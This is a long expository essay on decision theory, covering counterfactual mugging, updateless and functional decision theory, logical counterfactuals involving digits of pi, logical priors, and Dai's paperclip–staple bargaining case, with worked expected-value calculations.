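Both agents would therefore pay up to $450 beforehand to be bound. With Nesov's own prize of $10,000, paying is worth $4,950 on average.

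Paying can be the better plan even if the predictor is imperfect. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, someone who would pay averages 500p − 50 dollars and someone who would refuse averages 500(1 − p), so paying is better when *p* is above 0.55. Lewis's threshold for Newcomb's problem, (1 + r)/2, gives the same figure with r = 0.1, since the $100 is a tenth of the prize.

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan she thinks best beforehand still seems best when the time comes to carry it out. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes CDT and EDT as dynamically inconsistent in counterfactual mugging. Agents who follow these theories still want what they wanted before, and only their probabilities have changed. People, by contrast, are often inconsistent because they are impatient, like someone who plans to save and then spends.

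### Choosing a policy

UDT removes the inconsistency by never asking which act is best now. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version in which the agent considers every possible policy *f*. The value of a policy is

V(f) = Σ P(h | f) × u(h)

Here *h* ranges over the possible histories of the world, u(h) is how good a history is, and P(h | f) is the prior probability of that history if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value, and when she observes *x*, she does what *f*\* assigns to *x*. Observing *x* does not change the probabilities she used to choose the policy.

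In counterfactual mugging, the two possible histories are heads and tails, each with probability ½. Paying when asked has an expected value of $450 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so a UDT agent pays even though she knows that the coin landed tails. By the calculations above, she also pays the driver and leaves the visible $1,000 behind.

She still responds to evidence. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent draws them one at a time and scores points for accurate forecasts. The policy with the best average score is to give red a probability equal to the share of red among the remaining balls, so after drawing one red ball she should say 4/9. An agent who updates would say the same. The two agents act differently only when what an agent would do after one observation affects how well she does after another.

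In Dai's original version, the agent chose the best act for the observation she had made, but used her prior to evaluate it. Dai later had the agent choose a whole policy instead. Suppose two copies of an agent wake in rooms 1 and 2, and each gets a prize only if they press different buttons. Working out the best button for room 1 doesn't determine what the copy in room 2 will do, whereas a policy such as "left in room 1, right in room 2" determines what both copies do.

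Choosing policies from the prior does not by itself lead an agent to cooperate with a copy. MacDermott and colleagues show this by combining CDT, EDT and FDT with updating and with not updating:

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defects |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperates |
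| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defects |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperates |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperates |

A CDT agent who doesn't update on her observations takes one box in Newcomb's problem because her policy causes the prediction. Her policy doesn't cause her copy's policy, so she still defects against the copy in the prisoner's dilemma. To cooperate, an agent needs a reason other than causation to treat the copy's move as connected with hers, and both EDT and FDT provide one.

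### Who gains when an agent ignores what she has seen?

Abram Demski distinguishes two kinds of case in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In *all-upside* cases, the agent who declines to update is herself better off. Demski's example is agent simulates predictor, a Newcomb problem in which the player can calculate what a weaker predictor has predicted. In *mixed-upside* cases, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent who decides is worse off, and the benefit goes to a possible self she no longer believes exists.

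Whether a mixed-upside bargain is good depends on the prior. If *q* is the prior probability of heads, paying in counterfactual mugging has an expected value of 1,000q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only if *q* is more than 1/11. Two agents with different priors can therefore disagree about whether to pay, and nothing they observe after the toss will settle the disagreement. They would not disagree in this way in an all-upside case, because not updating is better for both.

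A reader of Demski's post suggested a different distinction, arguing that in both kinds of case the gains go to different possible selves. In agent simulates predictor, the reader said, choosing differently can mean that the agent's apparent situation never arises, whereas an agent who refuses in counterfactual mugging still exists afterwards and has her $100. Demski agreed that all-upside choices rule out possible worlds with a certain improvement, while mixed-upside choices rule them out as a gamble.

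On this view, the hitchhiker's case is all-upside if the driver predicts perfectly. No traveller who would refuse to pay reaches town, so a traveller in town isn't giving up money that someone like her could have kept. If the driver is right 99% of the time, one refuser in a hundred reaches town and keeps the $1,000. That traveller is better off for having refused, so strictly speaking the case is mixed, though almost everyone who would refuse loses far more. The distinction between all-upside and mixed cases therefore seems to be partly one of degree.

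Demski thinks an agent may need separate methods for all-upside and mixed-upside cases, with firm guarantees for the first and some compromise for the second. Some proposed theories handle all-upside cases but not mixed-upside ones. Demski doubts that any natural theory would handle only mixed-upside cases.

### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A variant of counterfactual mugging turns the gamble into a certain gain. Omega tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way it lands. Omega then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid had the coin landed the other way. According to LessWrong, Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it thought of the problem independently.

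| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

The agent after heads and the agent after tails are like the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each saves $100 by refusing to pay, and each gets $10,000 if the other would have paid. A CDT agent who has seen heads treats Omega's prediction about tails as fixed, so she refuses. She would also refuse after tails, so she gets nothing either way. A UDT agent who thinks the coin is fair pays both times and gets $9,900 for certain. She would prefer another policy only if her prior gave one side a probability below 1/101.

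In this case, an agent who follows the rule of never considering what she would have done in a world she has ruled out is worse off in the actual world. This is a problem for anyone who uses that rule to defend refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging.

But the case doesn't show that she should pay in counterfactual mugging, because here she can pay for purely selfish reasons. If she thinks that she would make the same choice after heads as after tails, paying now is evidence that she herself will get the $10,000. If *p* is the probability of making the same choice, paying is worth 10,000p − 100 and refusing is worth 10,000(1 − p), so an EDT agent pays when *p* is above 0.505. She doesn't need to care about the self who saw tails, whereas in counterfactual mugging only that other self benefits.

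Charging $200 after tails and $100 after heads makes it less obvious that the two choices will match, but the agent still has a selfish reason to pay as long as some correlation remains. So the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma supports not updating in all-upside cases, but does little to settle the dispute over mixed-upside ones.

The gain is still guaranteed if a digit of pi replaces the coin. Omega tells the agent whether the 10,000th digit is odd or even and asks for $100. It pays her $10,000 if it predicts that her decision procedure would output "pay" when told the opposite. The digit could not have been different, but the prediction is well defined because her procedure can still respond to a false report about it. She gains $9,900 if she always pays and nothing if she never pays, whichever answer is true. In logical counterfactual mugging, where a mathematical fact decides whether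 she is asked to pay or is eligible for the prize, the comparison between paying and refusing depends on how likely each answer seemed beforehand.

### Why pay for a world that did not happen?

Nesov took this objection seriously. The usual argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem is that rational agents should win, and after tails the agent who keeps her $100 appears to be winning. The fact that she would have committed herself to paying doesn't answer the objection, because she had no chance to do so, and it is not obvious why she should keep a promise she never made.

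One reader of Nesov's post answered with a story. While a woman is out, a company comes to her house selling the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize. Her neighbour Bob buys one for her for $100, and it loses. Most people would think she owes Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob is a friend, and repaying him encourages him to do such favours again. In Nesov's problem, Omega will never return, and nobody took a risk on the agent's behalf.

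Suppose that in a card game, Alice gets a high or a low card with equal chance and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that her card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she gets a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says ½ and she loses 25 cents each time.

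When Alice is dealt a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents but helps the version of her who was dealt a high one. Good card players do this without finding it strange, but they usually play many hands, so they can expect to benefit later. In a single hand, the policy helps only if Bob can tell how she plays. Someone who objects to paying Omega can object to hiding the low card for the same reason.

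Neal's argument for giving way to a simulator applies here too, since the agent who hears that the coin landed tails might be the simulation that Omega runs after heads. A CDT agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent again values paying at $450. But this argument for paying depends on her not knowing that the coin landed tails, so it doesn't help with the original question of what to do if she does know.

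UDT has trouble here because its answer depends on the prior. Another reader of Nesov's post imagined "No-mega", who pays people if it predicts that they would *refuse* Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, and the prize is $1,000 from either. The expected value of a policy of paying Omega is $450(1 − *p*), and that of refusing is $1,000*p*. Paying is the better policy only if *p* is below 9/29, or about 31%.

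An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once Omega appears, but a UDT agent can't, because her policy for meeting Omega also determines what No-mega pays her. Nesov's readers reasonably replied that she has no special reason to expect No-mega. But the recommendation to pay then depends on her prior about which predictors exist, as well as on the fair coin.

### Resolve, binding and self-recommendation

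Philosophers discussed whether to keep to such plans long before UDT. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want to do later and picks the best plan that she will carry out. In the desert, she foresees that she won't pay, so she looks for a way to bind herself to pay. Edward McClennen defended *resolute* choice in 1990. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later keeps to it because she adopted it, so she pays when she reaches town.

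Resolve is enough for the hitchhiker, who can make a plan in the desert, but not for Nesov's agent, who first hears of the bargain after losing the toss. A rule Meacham describes covers both cases. The agent values each complete strategy using her *initial* probabilities and utilities, then does what the best strategy prescribes. This is close to UDT. Meacham stresses that, unlike the proposals of McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman, the rule doesn't require her to have made any commitment.

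A defender of CDT or EDT can blame these losses on the inability to bind oneself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued this in 2004 with a case that has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of value to her, and each piece is worth a share in proportion to its size, but she loses 10 units if she eats infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does with the other pieces, eating the one on offer makes her slightly better off, so she eats them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after some large number of pieces, she would get nearly all the pleasure and avoid the loss.

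Meacham thinks that this defence addresses a different problem, one in which Eve can bind herself, and that doing well in it does not excuse doing badly in the original. The defence would be plausible if no rule could avoid the loss without binding, but Meacham's own rule does.

These cases also bear on whether a decision theory should recommend that people follow it. By EDT's own standard, someone about to face transparent boxes would do better to follow a theory that recommends taking one box whatever she sees. By CDT's standard, Eve would similarly do better to follow a different theory. Meacham counts this against both theories, but only when the agent expects to keep her memory, her values and her ability to follow the rule. A theory is not at fault if someone who expects to forget a coin toss would prefer her future self to bet by a different rule.

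A stronger argument in the replies to Demski is that an agent who can change itself, and who expects to meet Omega tomorrow, should turn itself into one that pays. If AI systems would soon abandon a theory that updates, the argument goes, studying such theories is a waste of time. Demski answers that nobody knows how to combine full updatelessness with logical uncertainty, and that people may have to give up some of this consistency.

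The argument also has a gap, because it gives the agent a reason to change only before the toss, when she still expects to benefit. A CDT or EDT agent who has already seen tails has no reason to become a payer. She will favour UDT if she judges theories by her earlier probabilities but not if she judges them by her present ones, so each standard supports the theory that already uses it. According to Meacham, the objection that an agent should use her current probabilities is similarly circular, because it assumes the theory in dispute.

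One drawback of Meacham's rule is that it requires an alcoholic to go to the bar even though she expects to drink there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Another drawback is that the rule depends on which probabilities count as initial. They could be the first the agent ever had or those she should have had with no evidence, and the two may lead to different acts.

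*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* offers a way to keep that theory's verdicts without accepting the theory, by treating paying as cooperation with one's past self, a consideration separate from the theory of rational choice. This makes paying look less absurd, since people often honour commitments that no longer benefit them. The account fits the hitchhiker better than it fits Nesov's agent, whose past self had never heard of Omega.

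### Should results decide?

Preston Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) gives the most developed form of the argument from results. It compares a decision theorist to a scientist testing a drug, who must first choose what to vary. If the experiment varies the *act* and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If it varies the *theory* people follow, those who follow a one-boxing theory are much richer, whether or not the boxes are transparent. Greene argues for varying the theory, because it would be odd if being rational made people worse at getting what they want.

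Greene's test favours smoking in the smoking lesion case despite the correlation between smoking and the lesion, because neither smoking nor following a theory that permits it affects who has the lesion. EDT also does less well than its supporters might hope in a case from Arntzenius that Meacham describes. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

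An EDT agent who hears that she will win her bet would rather win $2, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1. So she always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of $7 over the ten games. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7. Before hearing the prediction, an EDT agent would have bound herself to bet on the Yankees too.

Critics deny that wealth measures rationality. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz extends the causal decision theorists' usual reply to transparent boxes, arguing that taking both is rational even though people who take one usually end up richer. Greene replies that the predictor rewards one-boxing, not irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly agree that it would be unfair to reward people for following the rule "always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet",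 but they see nothing unfair in rewarding a predicted act.

No-mega passes this test of fairness, however, because its reward depends on a predicted act. It pays only those who it predicts would refuse to pay Omega. So how well a theory does depends on which predictors people are likely to meet, as well as on whether each predictor is fair.

Results also depend on whom the experiment includes. If it follows everyone from before the toss, people who would pay Omega average $450 and people who would refuse average nothing. If it includes only those who have already seen tails, the refusers are $100 ahead. Likewise, among players who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Greene varies theories instead of acts, but this does not settle when to start counting, and someone who thinks an agent should update will start after the observation.

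## What changes when the coin in counterfactual mugging is a fact of mathematics?

When someone pays Omega after losing a coin toss, the coin could have landed the other way. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin with a digit of pi, which could not have been different. Omega tells the agent that it has calculated the 10,000th decimal digit, which is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks her for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on an even digit. Nesov called this logical counterfactual mugging.

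For an agent who has not calculated the digit and thinks it equally likely to be odd or even, paying is worth $4,950 on average, just as with a coin. But the digit could only have been 8, so the world in which she collects the prize is mathematically impossible. Nesov wanted to counter the intuition that this matters. In his view, a decision "could" go either way only in the sense that the agent considers both cases while deciding, and she can also consider both cases when she has not calculated the digit.

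### Omega edits the program

Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even, when it is in fact odd. To show how, Nesov moves on to the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Suppose the agent is a program that calculates the digit and hands over $100 if it is odd and nothing otherwise.

If Omega runs this program as written, the program calculates 5, finds that 5 is odd and hands over $100. That doesn't show Omega how the program would respond to an even digit, so Omega replaces the test for oddness, including the calculation, with "false". The resulting code amounts to "if false, hand over $100", which hands over nothing, so Omega keeps the $10,000.

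This procedure is not contradictory, because Omega runs a slightly different program, with a fixed value in place of the calculation of pi. It doesn't make a correct calculation come out wrong. Nesov compares this to the coin version, in which Omega takes an agent who knows that the coin landed heads and replaces that knowledge with "tails".

### Why Dai thought the agent could win either way

Nesov's post grew out of a disagreement with Wei Dai, who saw no reason for an agent to ignore her own calculation. Dai's agent follows the same rule as the program above. If the digit is even, Omega asks her for $100. She calculates that it is even and refuses, so she loses nothing. If the digit is odd, Omega simulates her to see what she would do. The simulated agent also calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so the real agent gets $10,000.

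Nesov answered that Omega works out what she would do if the digit were even, not what she will do in reality, and her rule for even digits is to refuse. The table gives the average result of each rule if the digit is equally likely to be even or odd.

| Agent's rule | Omega runs her program as it is | Omega edits the result of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay only if the calculated digit is odd | $5,000 | $0 |
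| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Dai and Nesov both did the arithmetic correctly, but they were describing different Omegas. Using the calculation earns her an extra $50 against the first Omega and costs her $4,950 against the second.

### Which versions are well defined?

Readers of Nesov's post pointed out that "what the agent would do if the digit were even" has several possible meanings. It can mean what she would do if someone *told* her that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, which Omega can find with a false report, as in the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. But this method fails if she has time to check. She calculates that the digit is odd, realises that an honest Omega would call it even only in a simulation, and pays there at no cost to herself. When the report is true she refuses, so Dai's rule earns $5,000 again. If she has no time to check, she can't tell whether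 the report is true and must respond in the same way in both cases, as in the version with a coin.

Omega's question can also mean what she would do if Omega altered her code, and the answer then depends on what Omega alters. In Nesov's example the calculation sits in one labelled place, but a real program might scatter it through thousands of lines. It might also calculate the digit by two methods. If Omega edits only the first, the two results disagree, and the program can infer tampering and pay. Outside the simulation the results agree, and the program refuses whenever the digit is even. This program averages $5,000, while an otherwise identical program that uses only one method gets nothing.

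Nesov replied that Omega should edit whatever in the program stands for the answer to "is this digit odd?", because the meaning of the question determines what to edit. This doesn't give Omega a way to find it. One reader concluded that an agent who knew Omega's editing method, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite herself to suit it, whatever decision theory she started with. Therefore, if the test includes every such Omega, there is no theory that agents would always want to keep.

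Another comment treated the editing as a reason for the agent to doubt whether she is the original. When her calculation returns "even", the digit may really be even, or it may be odd and she may be the edited copy. If she thinks these equally likely, paying has an expected value of $4,950, for the same reason that Neal gives way to a simulator. She can then pay even if she is certain that the digit could not have been different.

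The hardest reading is the literal one, on which Omega asks what would happen if the digit *were* even. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible if-clause a counterpossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, explain that the standard theories, by Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, make every counterpossible true. On these theories, if Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured, and they would also not have been cured. Likewise, if the 10,001st digit were even, the agent would pay, and she would also refuse, so Omega learns nothing.

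Huang and Wen offer a logic in which some counterpossibles are false. Ordinary reasoning still holds under suppositions such as "gold has atomic number 50" and can fail only under outright contradictions. In their models, a function picks the situations to consult for each supposition, and the logic leaves the choice of function largely open. So Omega's question can have an answer in such a logic, but the logic alone does not determine it.

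The need for an answer also arises outside Omega's game. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems sensible to believe that much of the encryption on the internet would fail if P = NP were true, even after someone proves that P and NP differ. Formally, though, anything follows from a false statement.

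A program that judges options by searching for proofs can be misled when it can prove that the agent doesn't take one of them. For example, if an agent's code always picks the lowest of three payoffs, the program can prove that the agent doesn't pick the middle one. From this it can prove "if the agent picks the middle one, it gets the highest payoff", and it may recommend the middle one for that reason.

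Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory. This is reassuring for an agent who has not yet calculated the digit, but much less so for one who has. Schwarz suggests that an agent considering her own options can avoid false mathematics by supposing that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act, which is an ordinary possibility. The nearest equivalent for the digit is to suppose that someone has told her it is even, and that brings back the first reading.

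Readers of Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) proposed a rule based on the length of proofs. When two conflicting counterpossibles are both provable, Omega accepts the one with the shorter proof. Suppose the digit is odd and the agent always pays. There is a short proof from her code that she pays if the digit is even. Proving that she refuses if the digit is even requires first proving that the digit is odd, which takes much longer, so Omega counts her as a payer. If an agent would refuse on calculating an even digit, the shorter proof is that she refuses. The rule therefore agrees with Nesov's editing but doesn't require Omega to locate the calculation. It works badly if the digit has a short proof, since the agent could then lose the prize for reasons unrelated to her.

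Two versions avoid the impossible supposition. In one, which Nesov describes, Omega picks the *position* of the digit at random, so the problem is the same as the coin version. Omega finds out what the agent would do given an even digit by replacing position 10,001 with position 10,000, for which her program correctly calculates 8.

The other version keeps a single digit and relies on timing. At the start, neither Omega nor the agent can calculate the digit, though both will be able to later. While the digit is still unknown, Omega estimates the probability that she will pay *if the digit turns out to be even*, and commits to giving her $10,000 with that probability if it turns out to be odd. An agent who can be relied on to pay averages $4,950. An agent who follows Dai's rule averages nothing, because she will refuse to pay if the digit is even. So at least one version of the problem with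 a fixed digit is well defined and rewards paying, even though the agent knows for certain when she pays that the digit is even.

### If 1 were even

One reader asked Nesov whether he would still pay if Omega replaced the 10,000th digit of pi with the 10,000th positive integer, or with 0. If so, the reader wanted to know how Omega would work out what would happen if 0 were odd or 1 were even.

Nesov thought that these cases differ only in degree. All of the program's information about a distant digit comes from one calculation, so Omega can change the result and leave everything else alone. Almost everything a program does with numbers involves the oddness of 1, so editing that would be difficult, and the result would be far from obvious. He still trusted the general idea more than the intuition that nobody could make 1 even "in their mind".

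Another reader illustrated that difficulty by asking what 13 × 3 is if 3 × 3 is 8. Someone doing long multiplication would get 38. A computer working in binary never multiplies 3 by 3, so it would still get 39. Nesov asked in response *which* 3 × 3 the reader meant. The multiplication question has an answer only for a particular procedure, and two correct procedures can give different answers. The essay *How counterfactual are logical counterfactuals* raises the same kind of question about supposing that pi equals 3.

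This suggests a limit to Nesov's generalisation. If Omega changes the oddness of 1 wherever it occurs, it may also break the part of the program that evaluates Omega's offer. The broken program's behaviour would then be poor evidence of the agent's policy. An agent able to understand the offer has also probably never doubted that 1 is odd, so she was never uncertain in a way that would have made her want the deal.

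### The argument for a fixed logical prior

She does have such a state when the digit is distant, and Slepnev's argument for paying starts from it. In the argument, an AI that cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi has to write a successor program that will face Omega. The successor will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins or loses.

Omega asks the successor for money only if the digit is even, so the AI only has to decide whether the successor pays when asked. Having it pay means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that considers odd and even equally likely will accept. The successor will therefore pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even, although to the successor this may seem like paying because 2 + 2 = 4.

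Now suppose the AI itself faces Omega after gaining the power to calculate. If it refuses to pay, it does what it would have programmed a successor not to do. To be consistent, it seems to need a fixed *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using to choose policies even after it has proved some of those statements false. Slepnev found this conclusion startling but could not see how to avoid it.

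One weak point is the claim that the AI has only one thing to decide. If Omega runs the successor's code without editing it, the AI can do better by writing a successor that follows Dai's rule. The argument therefore supports paying only when Omega's method makes the successor's own calculation useless. A reader also objected to the idea of caring about impossible worlds. The reader argued that a prior over worlds can express how much an agent cares about each of them, but mathematical statements only describe worlds, and a false one has nothing to describe. Slepnev acknowledged that the argument might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent logical uncertainty.

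FDT does not automatically lead an agent to pay. In the version in *Operationalizing FDT*, an agent ignores any observation that depends on the output of her decision procedure. This is enough to make her pay in Parfit's hitchhiker, where she reaches town only because she is someone who pays. The digit of pi doesn't depend on her procedure, so she keeps her knowledge of it and refuses, unless she has separately adopted a logical prior.

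At a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop in 2013, Slepnev and the AI researcher Paul Christiano tried to construct such a prior. Slepnev described the attempt in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*. They wanted an agent that would pay Omega but would still calculate the digit if someone offered her a simple bet on it. Their first idea was to build theories one axiom at a time, rejecting only theories with a short proof of inconsistency. This failed because a theory can reach a point where adding an axiom and adding its negation both produce a short contradiction.

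The method they settled on uses theories such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even", and ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of the two is inconsistent, but the agent gives weight to both. She chooses among programs to run rather than single acts. For each program, she samples random proofs in each theory and sees how often they conclude that running it leads to a particular payoff. A program that calculates the digit and bets on the result wins a simple bet in both theories, so she prefers it to guessing. In counterfactual mugging, she chooses a program that pays. The construction shows that such an agent is possible in principle, but someone still has to choose the weights.

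### Paying for the same digit every week

The word "fixed" becomes harder to accept if Omega repeats the offer. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines that Omega makes the same offer every week, always using the same digit. A UDT agent pays every time, forever, because each payment is as good a deal by her prior as the first. After a hundred weeks she has given away $10,000 for the benefit of a world she has known all along to be impossible. Demski expects many people who were happy to pay once to feel foolish by then.

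His broader complaint is that a fixed prior can prevent learning. An agent needs a broad prior to discover what world she is in, and a broad prior includes some very odd worlds. Her prior might give a 50% chance to Lizard World, whose inhabitants richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. She might then refuse to pay Omega because of that reward, as she might because of No-mega, no matter how strong her evidence that she is on Earth.

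Demski considers requiring an agent to update on every fact *eventually*. Such an agent would pay Omega for a while and then stop. He doesn't fully endorse the requirement, and it reopens Slepnev's argument, because an agent who foresees that she will stop paying has a reason to rewrite herself now. Demski replied that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would keep her own design either. With a broad and ignorant prior, she might well rewrite herself by mistake. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results on when agents using several versions of UDT would keep their design.

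### Dai's paperclips and staples

By 2012 Dai was less sure that calculation could only help, and in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* he devised a case in which it seems to hurt both sides. The agent is a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about how many paperclips exist. Omega tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and its own calculation agrees. Because the digit is odd, Omega has put it in control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, Omega would have put a staple maximiser in control of a universe that could produce either 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips.

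| | Digit odd, paperclip maximiser in control | Digit even, staple maximiser in control |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever is in control keeps it | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| Whoever is in control hands it over | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

A staple maximiser now arrives and asks for control. It argues, correctly, that both maximisers would have agreed to swap before either knew the digit. At 50–50 odds, the paperclip maximiser would have expected 5 × 10^19 paperclips from swapping and 5 × 10^9 from not swapping.

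If the paperclip maximiser hands over control, it knows for certain that it will end up with no paperclips when it could have had 10^10. It also adopts a principle with no obvious stopping point. Dai asks what deals the maximiser would have made before it knew that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

Keeping control also has drawbacks. If Omega had explained the arrangement before the digit was known and let the paperclip maximiser rewrite itself as an agent that swaps, it would surely have done so. An agent that keeps control therefore has a decision theory that it would have given up paperclips to replace. Learning the digit also lowers its expected number of paperclips whatever the digit is, from 5 × 10^19 to either 10^10 or zero. Ordinarily, if one possible answer would lower an agent's expectation, another would raise it.

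One participant in the discussion defended keeping control, arguing that both maximisers can calculate the digit, so a joint strategy may rely on it. Such a strategy gives no weight to the impossible universe, so the staple maximiser has nothing to offer. The participant later changed sides more than once and finally admitted to not knowing how to decide such cases.

Nesov's problem is incomplete until someone says how Omega evaluates an impossible situation. Dai's case avoids this objection because the digit is odd and the agent must either keep control or give it up, so the problem can be stated without a counterpossible. Solving it still requires one. To judge whether the swap is fair, the agent must ask whether the staple maximiser would have handed over control if the digit had been even.

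Dai thought that two people building an AI together might face a similar choice. They could agree now on how much weight the AI gives to each person's goals, though they would probably find later that the weights were wrong. Or they could let the AI set the weights once it knows more, but by then one of them may no longer have any reason to compromise.

### Can a weak agent know that the digit is hard?

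The argument for paying depends on the agent being unable to calculate the digit yet but understanding the rest of the problem. A comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* tests this with a model in which the agent and Omega both reason by searching for proofs. The agent can find only short proofs, while Omega can find medium-length ones, which are enough to simulate the agent completely. Settling whether the digit is odd or even takes a long proof. If the digit is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000 provided Omega can prove "if the digit is even, she pays".

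The agent looks for short proofs about what she would get in each case and chooses the act with the highest total. For paying, she finds −$100 and $10,000, a total of $9,900. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded her anyway, so that she got $0 and $10,000. That would require a medium-length proof that she pays if the digit is even. But if she refuses, Omega can also prove that she refuses, and the two proofs together would make a medium-length proof that the digit is odd. By assumption, no medium-length proof about the digit exists, so she pays.

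The agent herself can't follow the last step of this argument, because she doesn't know that the digit is hard. For all she can prove, there is a medium-length proof that it is odd. Omega could then prove *anything* of the form "if the digit is even, ...", including that she pays, and it would reward every agent. To rule this out, she would have to prove that no such proof exists, which is far beyond an agent limited to short proofs. She pays only because she cannot work out what would happen if she refused, so this is less of a success for UDT than it looks.

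Demski thought the trouble might come from insisting on proof. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as calculation goes on, so an agent using it could guess from experience that a digit is hard to compute. If she can't guess this, she is right to take seriously the possibility that Omega will find the digit easy to compute. The model's author partly accepted this. An agent who can make such guesses could choose a policy after a short, fixed amount of thought, which is the idea behind policy selection.

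### An Omega that chooses its facts

It is clear what makes Omega's offer fair when it depends on a coin flip, but Omega can choose which mathematical fact to use. Many complicated statements look like even bets but are false. If Omega searches for such statements and offers a prize if the one it picks is true, an agent who pays because she was uncertain beforehand will lose $100 every time and never win the prize.

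Nesov ruled this out by stipulation. His Omega is not trying to make money, and its decision to play does not depend on the digit. An agent who cannot be sure of this can include her doubts in the calculation. If she thinks in advance that Omega has rigged its choice with probability *u*, then with Nesov's sums a policy of paying is worth

(1 − u) × 4,950 − u × 100

This is positive as long as *u* is below about 98%. The prize is so large that mere suspicion of rigging isn't a good reason to refuse, though good evidence of it would be.

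Omega can also remove the suspicion by tossing a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit wins the prize. The agent then has a one-half chance of being on the winning side whatever the digit is, even if she already knows it. Before the toss, she would want to be someone who pays, for the same reason as in the original problem.

In the discussion of Demski's post, participants disagreed about whose uncertainty should count. One reader suggested that the agent should reconstruct how Omega chose its fact and use that process instead of her own ignorance. Demski objected that she would then accept some terrible deals, such as giving up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world she has always thought absurdly unlikely, just because Omega considers that world likely. The reader agreed that she probably shouldn't pay if the counterfactual world is one where the second prime number is 4.

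Demski distinguished two cases in which Omega offers an agent a bet on a statement as absurd as "P and not P". If the agent already knows that this is the only bet Omega will ever offer, it should refuse, because it could never have won. If Omega draws its statements by a process that is as likely to produce true statements as false ones, the agent might pay even on this one, as part of a policy that does well on average over all the statements Omega could have drawn.

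## Does it work to update on calculations but not on observations?

An agent can use everything she calculates but still choose her policy as if she had observed nothing. She would then refuse to pay for the sake of a world that arithmetic rules out, but would still pay when the outcome depends on a coin flip. A commenter on an essay by the researcher Martín Soto suggested this compromise in 2024.

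*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes a trade-off that comes with every piece of information. An agent who learns a digit of pi and lets it affect her choices will do better wherever the digit is useful. But she stops coordinating with the self she would have been if the digit had been different, and gives up whatever the two could have gained together. Many theories lie between updating on everything and updating on nothing, and the commenter thought the natural place to draw the line was between calculations and observations.

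### The proposal and its price

UDT's formula for the value of a policy *f* weights each possible history *h* by its prior probability. The proposal lets those probabilities change as the agent calculates:

V(f) = Σ P_C(h | f) × u(h)

Here P_C is her prior after correcting it for C, the results of all her calculations so far. Her observations do not enter the sum. She uses them only afterwards, to look up which act the best policy assigns to them.

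Suppose an agent who updates on calculations but not on observations sees a coin land tails and calculates that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8. When she compares policies, she still assigns a probability of one half to the coin landing heads, but zero to the digit being odd.

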